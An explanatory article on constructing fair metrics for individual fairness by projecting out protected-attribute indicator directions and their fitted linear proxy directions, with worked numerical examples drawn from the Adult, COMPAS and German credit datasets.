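# Building fair metrics by projecting out protected attributes and their linear proxies

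## What a fair metric is and why it has to be built

A fair metric is a distance between people that ignores characteristics a decision should not depend on, such as gender or race. These characteristics are called protected attributes. Fair metrics are part of algorithmic fairness, the area of machine learning that deals with discrimination by models that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or early release from prison.

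Two people apply for the same loan. They have the same age, schooling, occupation, working hours and savings, but one is a woman and a wife, and the other is a man and a husband. For a lender, the distance between them should presumably be zero or close to it. Suppose gender, "wife" and "husband" each have a column that holds 0 or 1, and the lender has rescaled columns such as years of schooling so that one unit is one standard deviation. The two applicants differ by 1 in three columns, so the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between them is √3, about 1.73. Two otherwise identical women who differ by a full standard deviation in both schooling and working hours are closer together, at √2, about 1.41, even though their qualifications are quite different.

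### Treating similar people similarly

The distance matters because one of the main definitions of fairness rests on it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the old principle that similar people deserve similar treatment into an inequality. Their classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, say a 70 per cent chance of approval. For every pair of people x and y it must satisfy

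D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where d is the distance between the people and D the distance between their outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the gap between the two approval probabilities. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, write the same condition with a constant L: the distance between two outputs is at most L times the distance between the two inputs. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The requirement as a whole is individual fairness.

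With L = 1, two applicants at distance 0.05 may have approval chances that differ by at most five percentage points. At distance 0 their chances must be identical. At distance 1 or more the condition has no effect, since probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Using probabilities matters because a hard cut-off would approve one applicant and refuse another who falls just short, and no reasonable L permits a jump of 1 in the output for a tiny change in the input.

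Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, point out that a model which treats everybody identically satisfies the inequality trivially, so the practical task is to find the most accurate model that satisfies it. The inequality also has no content until somebody supplies d. If d sets the wife and the husband 1.73 apart, a lender can approve him and refuse her without violating the inequality.

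Yurochkin and colleagues call two people "comparable" rather than "similar" when the fair metric places them close together, because they may still differ in their protected attributes. The word "metric" is also slightly loose, because a fair metric deliberately gives distance 0 to some points that differ in their protected attributes, while a metric in the strict sense never gives distance 0 to two different points. Dwork and colleagues require only that the distance d be symmetric, never negative, and 0 between a person and themselves.

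Most research on algorithmic fairness has instead used group fairness, which requires a statistic of a model's decisions, such as an error rate or an approval rate, to be equal across groups. Much of its appeal is that it can be checked without a distance, but equal averages can hide unfair treatment of individuals. MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *SenSR* (2019) gives the example of a lender that equalises the average credit limits of men and women by granting very high limits to women in California and low ones to all other women. As an invented illustration, suppose men average 10,000 dollars and one woman in ten lives in California. Limits of 55,000 dollars for women in California and 5,000 for other women would bring the women's average to exactly 10,000, so the lender would pass the test even though nine women in ten get half the men's average. Individual fairness does not guarantee equal group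 averages either. Dwork and colleagues proved that it does so only when the two groups' distributions are close under d, meaning that little total movement would turn one into the other. The choice of metric therefore also determines how much group fairness individual fairness provides.

### The missing metric

Dwork and colleagues did not say how to obtain the metric d. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to continual revision. They conceded that justifying the availability of such a metric was among the hardest parts of their framework. A few tasks already have something usable, such as credit scores for loans, insurance risk scores, and combinations of grades and test results for some college admissions. But Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics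 from Data*, knew of no widely accepted fair metric for most machine learning tasks, and reported that practitioners had dismissed individual fairness as impractical for that reason. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, still blame the difficulty of obtaining the metric for the limited use of individual fairness, even in personalised medicine, where they think group averages are least useful.

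Part of the difficulty is that similarity depends on the task. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, whose records look very different but who may have a similar risk of stroke. Subtracting one record from the other would not reveal this similarity.

Asking people is the obvious remedy, but it has its own difficulties. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment on tools that predict reoffending. Crowdworkers see pairs of people whom a similarity function rates as highly similar, along with the outcome each person received, and judge whether the outcomes were fair. If a function that includes race conflicts with those judgments significantly more often than one that omits it, race should be left out. This procedure assumes that crowdworkers mostly agree. Shah (2026),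 in *Elicited Adaptation*, instead starts from the premise that communities may disagree about which comparisons deserve protection and how large a gap in scores to tolerate.

Mukherjee and colleagues answer that in many areas people agree about fairness more than they disagree, and that a metric can at least encode what they agree on. This seems the right way to read the projection method too. It requires agreement only on a short list of attributes that should not count, and gets everything else from the data. Who should draw up that list and what else is relevant to a decision remain separate disputes.

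### Measuring distance while ignoring a direction

*Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (Vargo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy loan problem in which each applicant is a point on a graph. The horizontal coordinate is the percentage of nonwhite residents in the applicant's zip code, and the vertical coordinate is a credit score. If only the credit score should count, the fair distance between two applicants is the difference in their credit scores. Applicants at (−2, 0.5) and (2, 0.5) are therefore 0 apart under the fair metric, although the ordinary straight-line distance between them is 4.

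The toy problem also shows what can go wrong without a fair metric. Vargo and colleagues placed 125 synthetic applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods and 25 in mostly nonwhite ones. Ordinary boosted decision trees (a model that adds up many small trees of yes-or-no questions) set a markedly higher credit-score threshold for applicants in mixed and mostly nonwhite areas. Training with the fair metric produced roughly the same threshold in all neighbourhoods.

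We need a few terms to generalize this. A feature vector is the list of numbers that describes one person. Subtracting one person's vector from another's gives a difference vector, an arrow from one dot to the other. A direction is an arrow for which only the line it points along matters; the horizontal direction, for example, is (1, 0). The span of a set of directions is everything one can reach by adding up multiples of them, so a single direction spans a line and two that are not parallel span a plane. Orthogonal projection splits any arrow into a part inside a span and a part at right angles to the span. Projecting a direction out means keeping only the second part.

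The direction to ignore need not run along an axis. Let v = (0.8, 0.6), an arrow of length 1, and let two people differ by z = (2, 1). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, which is how far z runs along v. That part of z is 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32). Subtracting this from z leaves (0.24, −0.32), which has length 0.4. The ordinary distance between the two people is √5, about 2.24, but they are only 0.4 apart when differences along v are ignored.

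A single formula covers this case and many others:

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ S (x − y)

S is a square table with one row and one column for each feature, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The formula is a quadratic form, and statisticians call the distance a Mahalanobis distance. S must be positive semidefinite, so that the formula never gives a negative number. If S is the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, d is the ordinary straight-line distance. Unequal diagonal entries weight some features more than others. The distance ignores a span if S = I − P, where P is the matrix that projects onto that span. For the direction v above, S has rows (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64), and the formula gives 0.16, the square of 0.4.

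Much of the research on fair metrics is about how to choose S. Olson and colleagues estimate it from experts' answers to questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?". The projection method builds S from a list of directions, which requires no such answers but is less flexible. It ignores the part of a difference that lies in the span of those directions, counts the perpendicular part in full, and cannot give either part a reduced weight. Removing two non-parallel directions from two-dimensional data would leave nothing to measure, but real data have more dimensions. For example, Vargo and colleagues encode the German credit data set, a standard collection of 1,000 loan records, as 62 features and remove two directions.

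### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the gender column does not fully remove gender from the distance between two applicants. Deletion projects out the indicator direction, the vector with 1 in the gender coordinate and 0 everywhere else. For the wife and the husband applying for a loan, this shortens the distance from √3 to √2. The remaining distance comes from the "wife" and "husband" columns, which carry the same information as the gender column.

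Those columns are proxies, which are features, or combinations of features, that predict a protected attribute. Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding and treat it as a persistent weakness of "fairness through blindness", the policy of ignoring sex or race. Companies that practise redlining refuse financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or not white, but they can do so by address without ever mentioning race. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) makes the same objection to calling two people similar whenever their non-protected attributes match, because a zip code can reveal a good deal about ethnicity. A proxy can also exist without anyone knowing about it. Dwork and colleagues cite a study that used the preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own answer from his profile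 would hardly have hidden it.

Vargo and colleagues measured the leak on Adult, a data set that researchers use to predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. They deleted the gender column and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear model, to predict gender from the other features. It was right for nearly 80 per cent of people it had not seen before. About 67 per cent of the people in the data are men, by Yurochkin and colleagues' count, so guessing "man" every time would be right about 67 per cent of the time. Using the other features raises accuracy by about 13 percentage points over that baseline.

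The same linear model predicts gender by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding the results. Its coefficients form a vector in the feature space, called the proxy direction. This is the direction in which the remaining features shift as a record looks more like a woman's or a man's. Projecting it out along with the indicator direction removes much of the gender information that deletion left behind. On Adult, the coefficients are comparatively large in magnitude for "husband" and "wife". If they were nonzero only for those two columns, and equal and opposite, the distance between the two loan applicants would drop from 1.41 to exactly 0. A fitted model also gives some weight to other columns, so the distance is small but not zero.

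Finding the proxies for gender requires data on gender. Yurochkin and colleagues note that the protected attribute is needed only to learn the metric, and only for a subset of the people, not to train or use the classifier. The resulting metric is still an approximation. Vargo and colleagues describe theirs as a heuristic that does not capture information about every protected feature.

### From word embeddings to people

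The projection came from language processing. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, so that words with related meanings lie close together. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a 300-dimensional embedding built from Google News articles, which produced the analogy in the title. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. They could then split any word vector into a gender part along that direction and a remainder at right angles to it.

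The split let them measure indirect bias, meaning gender associations between two words that are both neutral by definition. "Receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", and the gender part accounted for 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball". For "pitcher" the figure was −1 per cent, which makes sense because pitchers play softball. Their repair removed the gender part from neutral words and left it in words such as "queen", whose meaning includes gender. They credit Ben Schmidt with independently proposing a simpler method, which removes gender dimensions from the embedding entirely. A fair metric on people is closer to Schmidt's method, because it applies the same projection to everyone.

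In *Debiasing representations by removing unwanted variation due to protected attributes*, Bower, Niss and colleagues (2018) explained the projection with a statistical model adapted from genetics, where researchers need to separate the variation in gene activity they want to study from other variation. In their version, a person's recorded features are the sum of a contribution from protected attributes, a contribution from permissible attributes (those a decision may rest on) and noise. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method then amounts to estimating the directions along which the protected attributes act and projecting the data onto the space orthogonal to them. Under the model's assumptions, the projected data are uncorrelated with the protected attributes among people with the same permissible attributes. Bower and colleagues also noted that if the permissible attributes act only along those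 same directions, the projection leaves only noise.

Both of these methods change the data. Yurochkin and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2018 paper, used the projection to define a distance instead. The model can then keep all of its features, and the metric enters through training, which penalises a model for doing much worse on one person than on a comparable one. For people whose protected attributes are on record, the metric takes four steps:

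1. For each protected attribute, write down its indicator direction.
2. Delete a protected attribute's column, fit a linear model that predicts the attribute from the other features, and keep the coefficients as a proxy direction.
3. Collect all combinations of these directions into the protected subspace, and let P be the projection onto it.
4. Measure the distance between two people x and y as the length of (I − P)(x − y).

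## Choosing the protected directions and fitting the proxy directions

The modeler has to choose the protected attributes before fitting any model, and the choice can differ between tasks. In *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, Vargo and colleagues protect age when predicting credit risk, because lenders in the United States may not base credit decisions on it. When predicting income, they protect only gender and race, although they acknowledge that age and relationship status could count as protected too. The metric should therefore ignore an age difference between two people in the first task but count it in the second. Regressions can't determine which attributes to protect, because they only find proxies for the listed attributes in the other columns.

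### Encoding the data and writing the indicator directions

The procedure starts from a table of numbers with one row per person. Vargo and colleagues standardise numerical features by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. They one-hot encode categorical features, giving each category its own column, with a 1 for people in that category and a 0 for everyone else. An attribute with two recorded values needs only one column.

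Suppose a table has five columns: gender (1 for a woman, 0 for a man), wife, husband, years of schooling and weekly working hours, the last two standardised. If gender is the protected attribute, its indicator direction is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). An attribute that occupies several one-hot columns needs an indicator for each. For example, two people of different races differ by 1 in one race column and by −1 in another, and removing the indicators of all the race columns removes any such difference. If the table has no column for the protected attribute, the metric can project out only the proxy directions.

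### Fitting a proxy direction

To find the proxy direction for gender, delete the gender column and fit a logistic regression that predicts gender from the other four. The model gives each person x a score

s(x) = w · x + b

where w holds one coefficient per column, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and b is a constant called the intercept. The predicted probability that the person is a woman is 1/(1 + e^(−s(x))). This is one half when the score is 0 and approaches 1 as the score grows. Fitting means choosing the w and b that make the recorded genders as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large coefficients.

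If the fitted coefficients are 2.0 for wife, −2.2 for husband, 0.1 for schooling and −0.4 for working hours, putting a 0 back in the place of gender gives the proxy direction (0, 2.0, −2.2, 0.1, −0.4). Yurochkin and colleagues set the gender column to 0 for everybody instead of deleting it, which gives the same direction because a column of zeros cannot improve the prediction, so the penalty keeps its coefficient at 0.

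People with a score of exactly 0 lie on a flat boundary between predicted women and predicted men, and w is perpendicular to that boundary. Only movement along w changes a record's score. After the projection removes w, this model gives everyone the same score, though another model may still be able to predict gender from what is left.

The fit has to exclude the gender column because otherwise the model would predict gender from itself. Ordinary least squares would give the gender column a coefficient of 1 and every other column a coefficient of 0, since that reproduces the answer without error. The "proxy" direction would then be the same as the indicator direction and add nothing to the protected subspace. A penalised fit might leave a little weight on "wife" and "husband", but only because of the penalty. The model's accuracy would also be close to perfect, so it would not measure how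 much the other columns reveal about gender.

The intercept plays no part because a distance depends only on differences between people. Subtract one person's score from another's and b cancels:

(w · x + b) − (w · y + b) = w · (x − y)

Changing b shifts the boundary without rotating it. If a data set has far more men than women, b absorbs much of that imbalance, and b does not affect the metric.

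The length and sign of w do not matter either, because a span depends only on the line each vector lies along. Predicting "man" instead of "woman" flips every sign in w but leaves the protected subspace unchanged. Because length doesn't matter, the projection removes a useless proxy direction as completely as a good one. If the other columns held no information about gender, the fit could still return a vector of small, accidental coefficients, and projecting it out would discard differences unrelated to gender.

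It is therefore useful to check how well the model predicts the attribute for people it has not seen. Plain accuracy can be misleading. Yurochkin and colleagues report that 86 per cent of the people in the Adult income data are white, so a model that always guesses "white" is right 86 per cent of the time without having found any proxy. Balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy within each true class, would be 50 per cent for that model, which is no better than chance.

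Only fitting the proxy directions requires the protected attribute, so a lender could record race for just a sample of applicants and still measure distances between all of them. The sample must be representative of all applicants. If it came from one city, the neighbourhood coefficients would reflect that city's pattern of segregation and might not apply elsewhere.

### Attributes with several classes and numerical attributes

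Logistic regression handles two classes. For an attribute with k classes, Yurochkin and colleagues use softmax regression, which has a coefficient vector a and an intercept b for each class and sets

P(class l | x) = exp(a_l · x + b_l) / [exp(a_1 · x + b_1) + … + exp(a_k · x + b_k)]

The protected subspace is the span of a_1 to a_k, again without the intercepts. These k vectors contain a redundancy, because adding the same vector c to each of them multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(c · x), which leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Only the differences between coefficient vectors carry information about the classes, and at most k − 1 of those differences are linearly independent.

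The redundancy can make the metric useless. Suppose there are three groups and three features, and the coefficient vectors are (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). They add up to zero and span a plane, and the third feature isn't used to predict the group. Adding c = (0, 0, 5) to each gives (2, −1, 5), (−1, 2, 5) and (−1, −1, 5), which produce exactly the same probabilities but span all three dimensions. A metric built from these vectors would give every pair of people a distance of 0. A penalty on squared coefficients prevents this because it is smallest when the vectors add up to zero, which makes each vector minus the sum of the others. Taking differences between the vectors before forming the span also works. With two classes, the penalised vectors are a and −a, which span a single line, as in logistic regression.

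Age is a number, and the usual choice for numerical attributes is ridge regression. It picks the coefficients that minimise

(sum of squared errors in predicted age) + α × (sum of squared coefficients)

where a larger α pulls the coefficients harder towards zero. There are no classes and so no boundary between them, but the coefficient vector has much the same meaning as before, since it points in the direction in which predicted age rises fastest. Vargo and colleagues choose α by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts records held out of the fit.

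The penalty also solves a problem with one-hot columns. The columns of a single categorical feature add up to 1 for every person, so adding 5 to each of their coefficients and subtracting 5 from the intercept doesn't change any prediction. Least squares without a penalty therefore has many equally good solutions, which point in different directions and would give different metrics. Among coefficients that give the same predictions, ridge regression chooses those with the smallest sum of squares.

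### The directions for Adult and German credit

The Adult dataset describes 45,222 people after researchers drop the incomplete records. Vargo and colleagues use eleven attributes, five numerical and six categorical, and encode them as 41 features. Gender and race each have one column, with race reduced to white and nonwhite. They keep both columns in the income model's training data to see how fair the model can become when it has direct access to gender and race.

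Three directions span the protected subspace: the gender indicator, the race indicator and a proxy for gender. The proxy comes from a logistic regression with an L2 penalty (on squared coefficients) of strength 0.1. This is the model with nearly 80 per cent accuracy, and it gives heavy weight to "husband" and "wife", two categories of the relationship feature. Vargo and colleagues could instead have declared relationship a protected attribute and removed its columns, which would have made the distance between an otherwise identical wife and husband zero. But that would also have erased the difference between married and unmarried people, even if that difference had nothing to do with gender. Projecting out the proxy direction is more selective, since it removes the combination of columns associated with gender.

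None of the three directions is a proxy for race. In the main text, Vargo and colleagues write that they learned the subspace from logistic regression classifiers "for gender and race" and then added the two indicators, which would make four directions. Their appendix lists three and describes only the gender classifier. The appendix is probably accurate, because they state that they follow the Adult set-up of Yurochkin and colleagues exactly, and that set-up has the same three directions. *SenSeI* (2020), which introduced another way of training individually fair models, also describes the earlier Adult metric as removing race, gender and a single logistic regression vector for gender.

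The metric removes the gender column and a fitted combination of gender proxies, but it has no proxy direction for race. It removes only the race column and any racial information that happens to lie along the gender proxy direction, so differences in occupation or marital status that reflect race can still increase the distance between a white and a nonwhite applicant. For race, this is close to fairness through blindness, which the proxy directions were meant to improve on.

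COMPAS is a data set of criminal defendants that researchers use to predict who will reoffend within two years. Vargo and colleagues remove three directions from it: the gender indicator, the race indicator and a fitted proxy for race. They fit no proxy for gender. Their encoding covers 5,278 people but has only seven features, so removing three directions leaves four dimensions for everything else.

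German credit is a simpler case, with one protected attribute. The 1,000 records have seven numerical attributes and 13 categorical ones. Some of the categories have a natural order, such as "all credits paid" and "past delays in payments", but Vargo and colleagues one-hot encode all 13 categorical attributes, which gives 62 features in total. They keep age as a standardised number and split people into those under 25 and those 25 or older only when reporting group results. The two directions in the protected subspace are the indicator for age and the coefficients of a ridge regression that predicts age from the other 61 features.

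Some of those coefficients show that the age proxy also contains information about marital status. The data set has a personal status feature that combines sex and marital status. Over ten random splits of the data, the average coefficient was 0.26 for divorced or separated men and −0.25 for married or widowed men. Because age is standardised, the model predicts that a divorced man is about half a standard deviation older than a married man whose record is otherwise the same. Projecting out the age proxy therefore removes part of the difference between these two men, even though marital status is not on the list of protected attributes.

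*Individually Fair Ranking* (2021), which adapts German credit to ranking applicants, uses the same pair of directions. It notes that age is correlated with gender in these data, so a metric built to ignore age may also reduce some gender differences. Whether this side effect is welcome depends on whether a lender may consider the correlated attribute.

### L1 and L2 penalties

IBM's Python library inFairness includes a routine for fitting these directions. It uses an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, while Yurochkin and colleagues and Vargo and colleagues use L2. The choice of penalty can change which differences the metric ignores, because the fitted coefficients define the directions that are projected out. In ordinary prediction, the choice is often a matter of preference.

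Suppose a table contains two identical columns that both record whether somebody is a wife, and predicting gender requires a total weight of 2 on them. The L2 penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 if the weight is split evenly and 2² = 4 if it is all on one column, so the L2 fit gives both columns a coefficient of 1. The L1 penalty is 2 either way, so the fitting program may well return (2, 0). A wife and an unmarried woman differ by (1, 1) in these columns. Projecting out the direction (1, 1) removes this difference entirely, but projecting out (2, 0) removes only the first column's share and leaves a distance of 1.

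Columns in real data are rarely exact copies, but they often overlap, as marital status and relationship do in the Adult dataset. An L1 penalty tends to give nonzero weights to only a few columns in an overlapping group. This makes the proxy direction easier to read and leaves out columns with only a weak, possibly accidental link to the protected attribute. The L2 penalty still seems the safer default for a fair metric, because L1 can give a proxy zero weight when another column carries the same information, and that proxy then still counts fully in the distance.

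### Which columns to delete before fitting

Vargo and colleagues delete only the attribute they are about to predict, so the race column is still in the table when they fit the gender model. The IBM routine deletes all protected columns before fitting. Race's coefficient in the gender model does not by itself affect the subspace, because the race indicator is already in the span and any multiple of it can be subtracted from the gender proxy.

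But the presence of the race column can change the other coefficients. Suppose religion and ethnicity are both protected, overlap almost completely, and can both be predicted from surnames. A model that predicts religion will give surnames a small coefficient if it can use the ethnicity column, but a large one if both protected columns are deleted. Deleting every protected column is better here, because the aim is to find out what the permitted columns reveal. When two protected attributes are nearly unrelated, the order of deletion should hardly matter.

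### What inFairness fits

The routine accepts the protected attributes in two forms. In the first, the user passes the whole table and says which columns are protected. The routine checks that each of these columns has only two values, removes them, and fits a logistic regression to predict each attribute from the remaining columns. By default it then returns two directions for every attribute: the coefficient vector, with zeros for the protected columns, and the indicator. Users who plan to drop the protected columns from their data can choose to leave out the indicators.

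In the second form, the user passes the protected attributes as a separate table, and the routine returns only coefficient vectors. It deletes nothing, so a user who passes gender separately but forgets to remove it from the main table will get a model that predicts gender from gender, which deletion is supposed to prevent. The fitted models stay available afterwards, and the documentation of IBM's *inFairness.distances.logistic_sensitive_subspace module* suggests using them to measure how well they predict the attributes. A perfect score would be a warning sign of this mistake.

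The documentation also describes the routine as softmax regression, but the code fits separate two-class models and stops with an error if an attribute has more than two values. A user whose data has five racial categories would have to turn them into five yes-or-no attributes. The five resulting coefficient vectors need not sum to zero, so they can span five dimensions, whereas those of a penalised softmax model sum to zero and span at most four. For age, the user would have to pick a cut-off such as 25, which discards the difference between a person of 30 and one of 70. The routine therefore cannot produce the two-direction metric for German credit, although a user can fit the ridge regression separately and pass the directions to the library's more general distance class. On Adult, the default settings with gender and race would produce four directions, which agrees with the main text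 of *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* but not with its appendix.

### One proxy or several

*Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021), which develops a statistical test for unfair models, fits proxies for both gender and race on Adult. It excludes the two protected columns from the features, so its protected subspace has no indicator directions and is the span of two coefficient vectors. Because the test audits models after training, its metric uses directions fitted on the test data, while the fair models being audited use directions fitted on the training data. The two sets of directions will not match exactly, even with the same fitting procedure.

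| Source | Data | Indicator directions | Proxy directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yurochkin and colleagues | Adult | gender, race | gender |
| Vargo and colleagues, appendix | Adult | gender, race | gender |
| Vargo and colleagues, appendix | COMPAS | gender, race | race |
| Vargo and colleagues, appendix | German credit | age | age |
| *Statistical inference for individual fairness* | Adult | none | gender, race |
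| IBM, default settings | any two-valued attributes | one per attribute | one per attribute |

Fitting a proxy for every protected attribute seems like the right default, and leaving one out should be justified. For example, a proxy could be left out if the other columns barely predict the attribute, because then the fitted direction is mostly noise and removing it discards information for no gain.

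Whether to keep the protected column in the data is a separate choice. Mukherjee and colleagues tested both options on Adult. They learned a matrix S, the table of weights in the distance formula, from labelled examples, then removed the gender proxy by replacing S with (I − P)S(I − P), where P projects onto the proxy direction. A proxy direction can therefore correct a metric obtained another way as well as build a new one. Without the gender column, the income model's predictions changed less often when the researchers altered people's recorded gender and race, as expected. With the column, the model was more accurate, had smaller gaps between groups, and changed its predictions less often when the researchers changed "husband" to "wife". One plausible explanation is that a model without the gender column relies more on "husband" and "wife" to infer gender.

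### Group averages instead of regression coefficients

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, use a variant that needs no regressions. They standardise the features, leave out the protected attributes, and compute the average feature vector of each protected group. They then project out the directions found by applying singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main directions in a table of numbers, to these averages. The protected attribute is again needed only to fit the projection and evaluate the result. With two groups, the averages lie on opposite sides of zero along a single line, because standardising sets the overall average to zero. With k groups, they span at most k − 1 dimensions, the same limit as for a penalised softmax model.

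The two approaches can give the same column very different weights. Suppose women in a data set work fewer hours than men, but only because wives work fewer hours. A regression that includes the "wife" column gives working hours almost no weight. The difference between the group averages includes the full gap in hours, so projecting it out removes more of what distinguishes a part-time worker from a full-time one. But it also makes the average woman and the average man identical in every remaining direction, which projecting out the regression coefficients does not guarantee.

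## Computing the distance on the residual space

Suppose a table has m features and the modeler has chosen k directions, including both indicator and proxy directions. These directions form the columns of an m × k matrix A. Multiplying A by a list c of k numbers gives a weighted sum of the directions, so every point in the protected subspace has the form Ac.

### The projection formula

Take two people x and y and their difference z = x − y. The aim is to split z into a part Ac inside the protected subspace and a remainder z − Ac in the residual space, which contains everything at right angles to the protected subspace. The remainder only has to be at right angles to each column of A, which gives k equations:

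Aᵀ(z − Ac) = 0

Rearranging gives AᵀAc = Aᵀz. If the k-by-k matrix AᵀA has an inverse, then c = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz. Multiplying by A gives the protected part of z, so the matrix that projects onto the protected subspace is

P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

These are also the equations of least squares regression. The list c holds the coefficients that best reproduce z from the protected directions, and the remainder is what those directions cannot reproduce. The fair distance is the length of the remainder:

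d(x, y) = ‖(I − P)(x − y)‖

P is symmetric, and projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so the squared distance is zᵀ(I − P)z, the quadratic form with S = I − P. By Pythagoras, it also equals ‖z‖² − ‖Pz‖². The fair distance therefore never exceeds the ordinary one, and adding a direction to A never increases it.

The factor (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the directions. If they are all at right angles, we can subtract the part of z along each direction separately. Otherwise, that subtracts some of z twice. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) span the whole plane, so removing both should leave nothing of z = (1, 0). Separate subtraction takes away (1, 0) and then (0.64, 0.48), which leaves an arrow of length 0.8. Such overlap is common. Vargo and colleagues keep the race column in the table when they fit the gender proxy, so any weight on race makes the proxy overlap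 with the race indicator.

### Different people at distance 0

The distance d is a pseudometric. It is symmetric and never negative, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from x to y is never more than the distance from x to a third person u plus the distance from u to y. This holds because (I − P)(x − y) is the sum of (I − P)(x − u) and (I − P)(u − y), and the lengths of vectors obey the triangle inequality. The distance fails to be a metric only because two different people are at distance 0 whenever their difference lies in the protected subspace.

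By the triangle inequality, two people at distance 0 from each other are equally far from everybody else. People at distance 0 from each other therefore form a class, and individual fairness requires the same outcome for everyone in it. Vargo and colleagues found that their training data often contained several different people at distance 0 from one another. These ties made one step of their training method harder to solve exactly, so they break the ties at random.

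With a single protected direction, the distance depends on an angle. If z makes an angle θ with the direction, the part of z along it has length ‖z‖ |cos θ|, and Pythagoras leaves

d(x, y) = ‖z‖ sin θ

In the earlier example, with z = (2, 1) and the direction (0.8, 0.6), the angle is about 10.3 degrees and its sine is about 0.18, which again gives a distance of 0.4.

### A worked example with six features

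Suppose a table has six columns: gender (1 for a woman), race (1 for a nonwhite person), husband, wife, education and weekly hours, with the last two in standard deviations. As in the Adult metric, the protected subspace has three directions:

- the gender indicator, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- the race indicator, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- the gender proxy, w = (0, 0, 2, −2, 0, 1)

The linear model behind w gives higher scores to men. Being a husband raises the score, being a wife lowers it, and longer hours raise it a little. The three directions are at right angles to one another, so AᵀA has only its diagonal entries, 1, 1 and 9, where 9 is the squared length of w. The projection therefore copies the gender and race entries of z and adds the part along w:

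Pz = (z₁, z₂, 0, 0, 0, 0) + (w · z / 9) w

A male husband and an otherwise identical female wife differ by z = (−1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0), which has length √3, or 1.73. Since w · z = 2 + 2 = 4, the part along w is 4/9 of w, or (0, 0, 8/9, −8/9, 0, 4/9). Subtracting this and the gender entry leaves

(I − P)z = (0, 0, 1/9, −1/9, 0, −4/9)

The squares add up to 18/81, so the distance is 0.47. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

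| Difference between two people | Ordinary distance | w · z | Fair distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Male husband and female wife | 1.73 | 4 | 0.47 |
| One standard deviation of education | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One standard deviation of hours | 1.00 | 1 | 0.94 |

Education keeps its full weight because it has no coefficient in w. Hours lose a little because they help to predict gender.

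The largest entry of the husband-wife remainder is in the hours column, although the two people work the same hours. This is because w combines being a husband with working longer, so subtracting a multiple of w also subtracts some hours. If the husband works t standard deviations more than the wife, the distance between them is 0.47 × |1 − 2t|. It reaches 0 at t = 0.5, where their difference in the last four columns is exactly half of w. With a standard deviation of 12 hours, a husband who works 46 hours and a wife who works 40 are therefore at distance 0, while a husband and wife who both work 40 are 0.47 apart. If she works 12 hours more than he does, the distance is 1.41. This ordering, a by-product of removing a direction that mixes several columns, is hard to defend as a view of who is similar to whom.

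### How close a husband and a wife end up

Vargo and colleagues write that the distance between a husband and an otherwise identical wife "will be small" under their Adult metric, because the gender proxy gives comparatively high weight to those two columns. Whether it is small depends on the angle between the proxy and the husband-wife difference. Without the gender entry, that difference has length √2. Its angle with the w above is 19.5 degrees, which has a sine of one third, so the distance is again 0.47. If the proxy were (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 2), the angle would be 54.7 degrees and the distance 1.15. Deleting only the gender column gives 1.41, so this second proxy would reduce the distance rather little.

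High weights are not enough, because all the other coefficients matter too. If the coefficients for husband and wife are a and −a, and the other coefficients have a combined length of r, the squared distance between the two people is

2r² / (2a² + r²)

The distance is below 0.1 only if r/a is less than about 0.1. Many small coefficients can together push r/a above that. The Adult encoding has 37 columns besides gender, race, husband and wife. Suppose each had a coefficient of 0.3 and the coefficients for husband and wife were 2 and −2. Husband and wife would have by far the highest weights, yet r would be 1.82 and the distance 0.77.

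The two weights also have to be about equal in size. If a fit puts a weight of 2 on "husband" and none on "wife" or anything else, the distance is 1, because the projection removes the husband column and leaves the wife column unchanged. Anyone who builds such a metric can easily calculate this distance from the fitted coefficients, and should do so before relying on the metric.

### Units

Changing the units of a column changes the metric, even when the linear model's predictions stay the same. Suppose the table records plain hours, with a standard deviation of 12. An unpenalised fit divides the hours coefficient by 12, which gives w = (0, 0, 2, −2, 0, 1/12) and leaves every person's score unchanged. But the husband-wife distance falls to 0.04, and a 12-hour gap counts as 12.0. Recording hours as a share of the 168-hour week has the opposite effect. One standard deviation is then 1/14 and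 the coefficient is 14.

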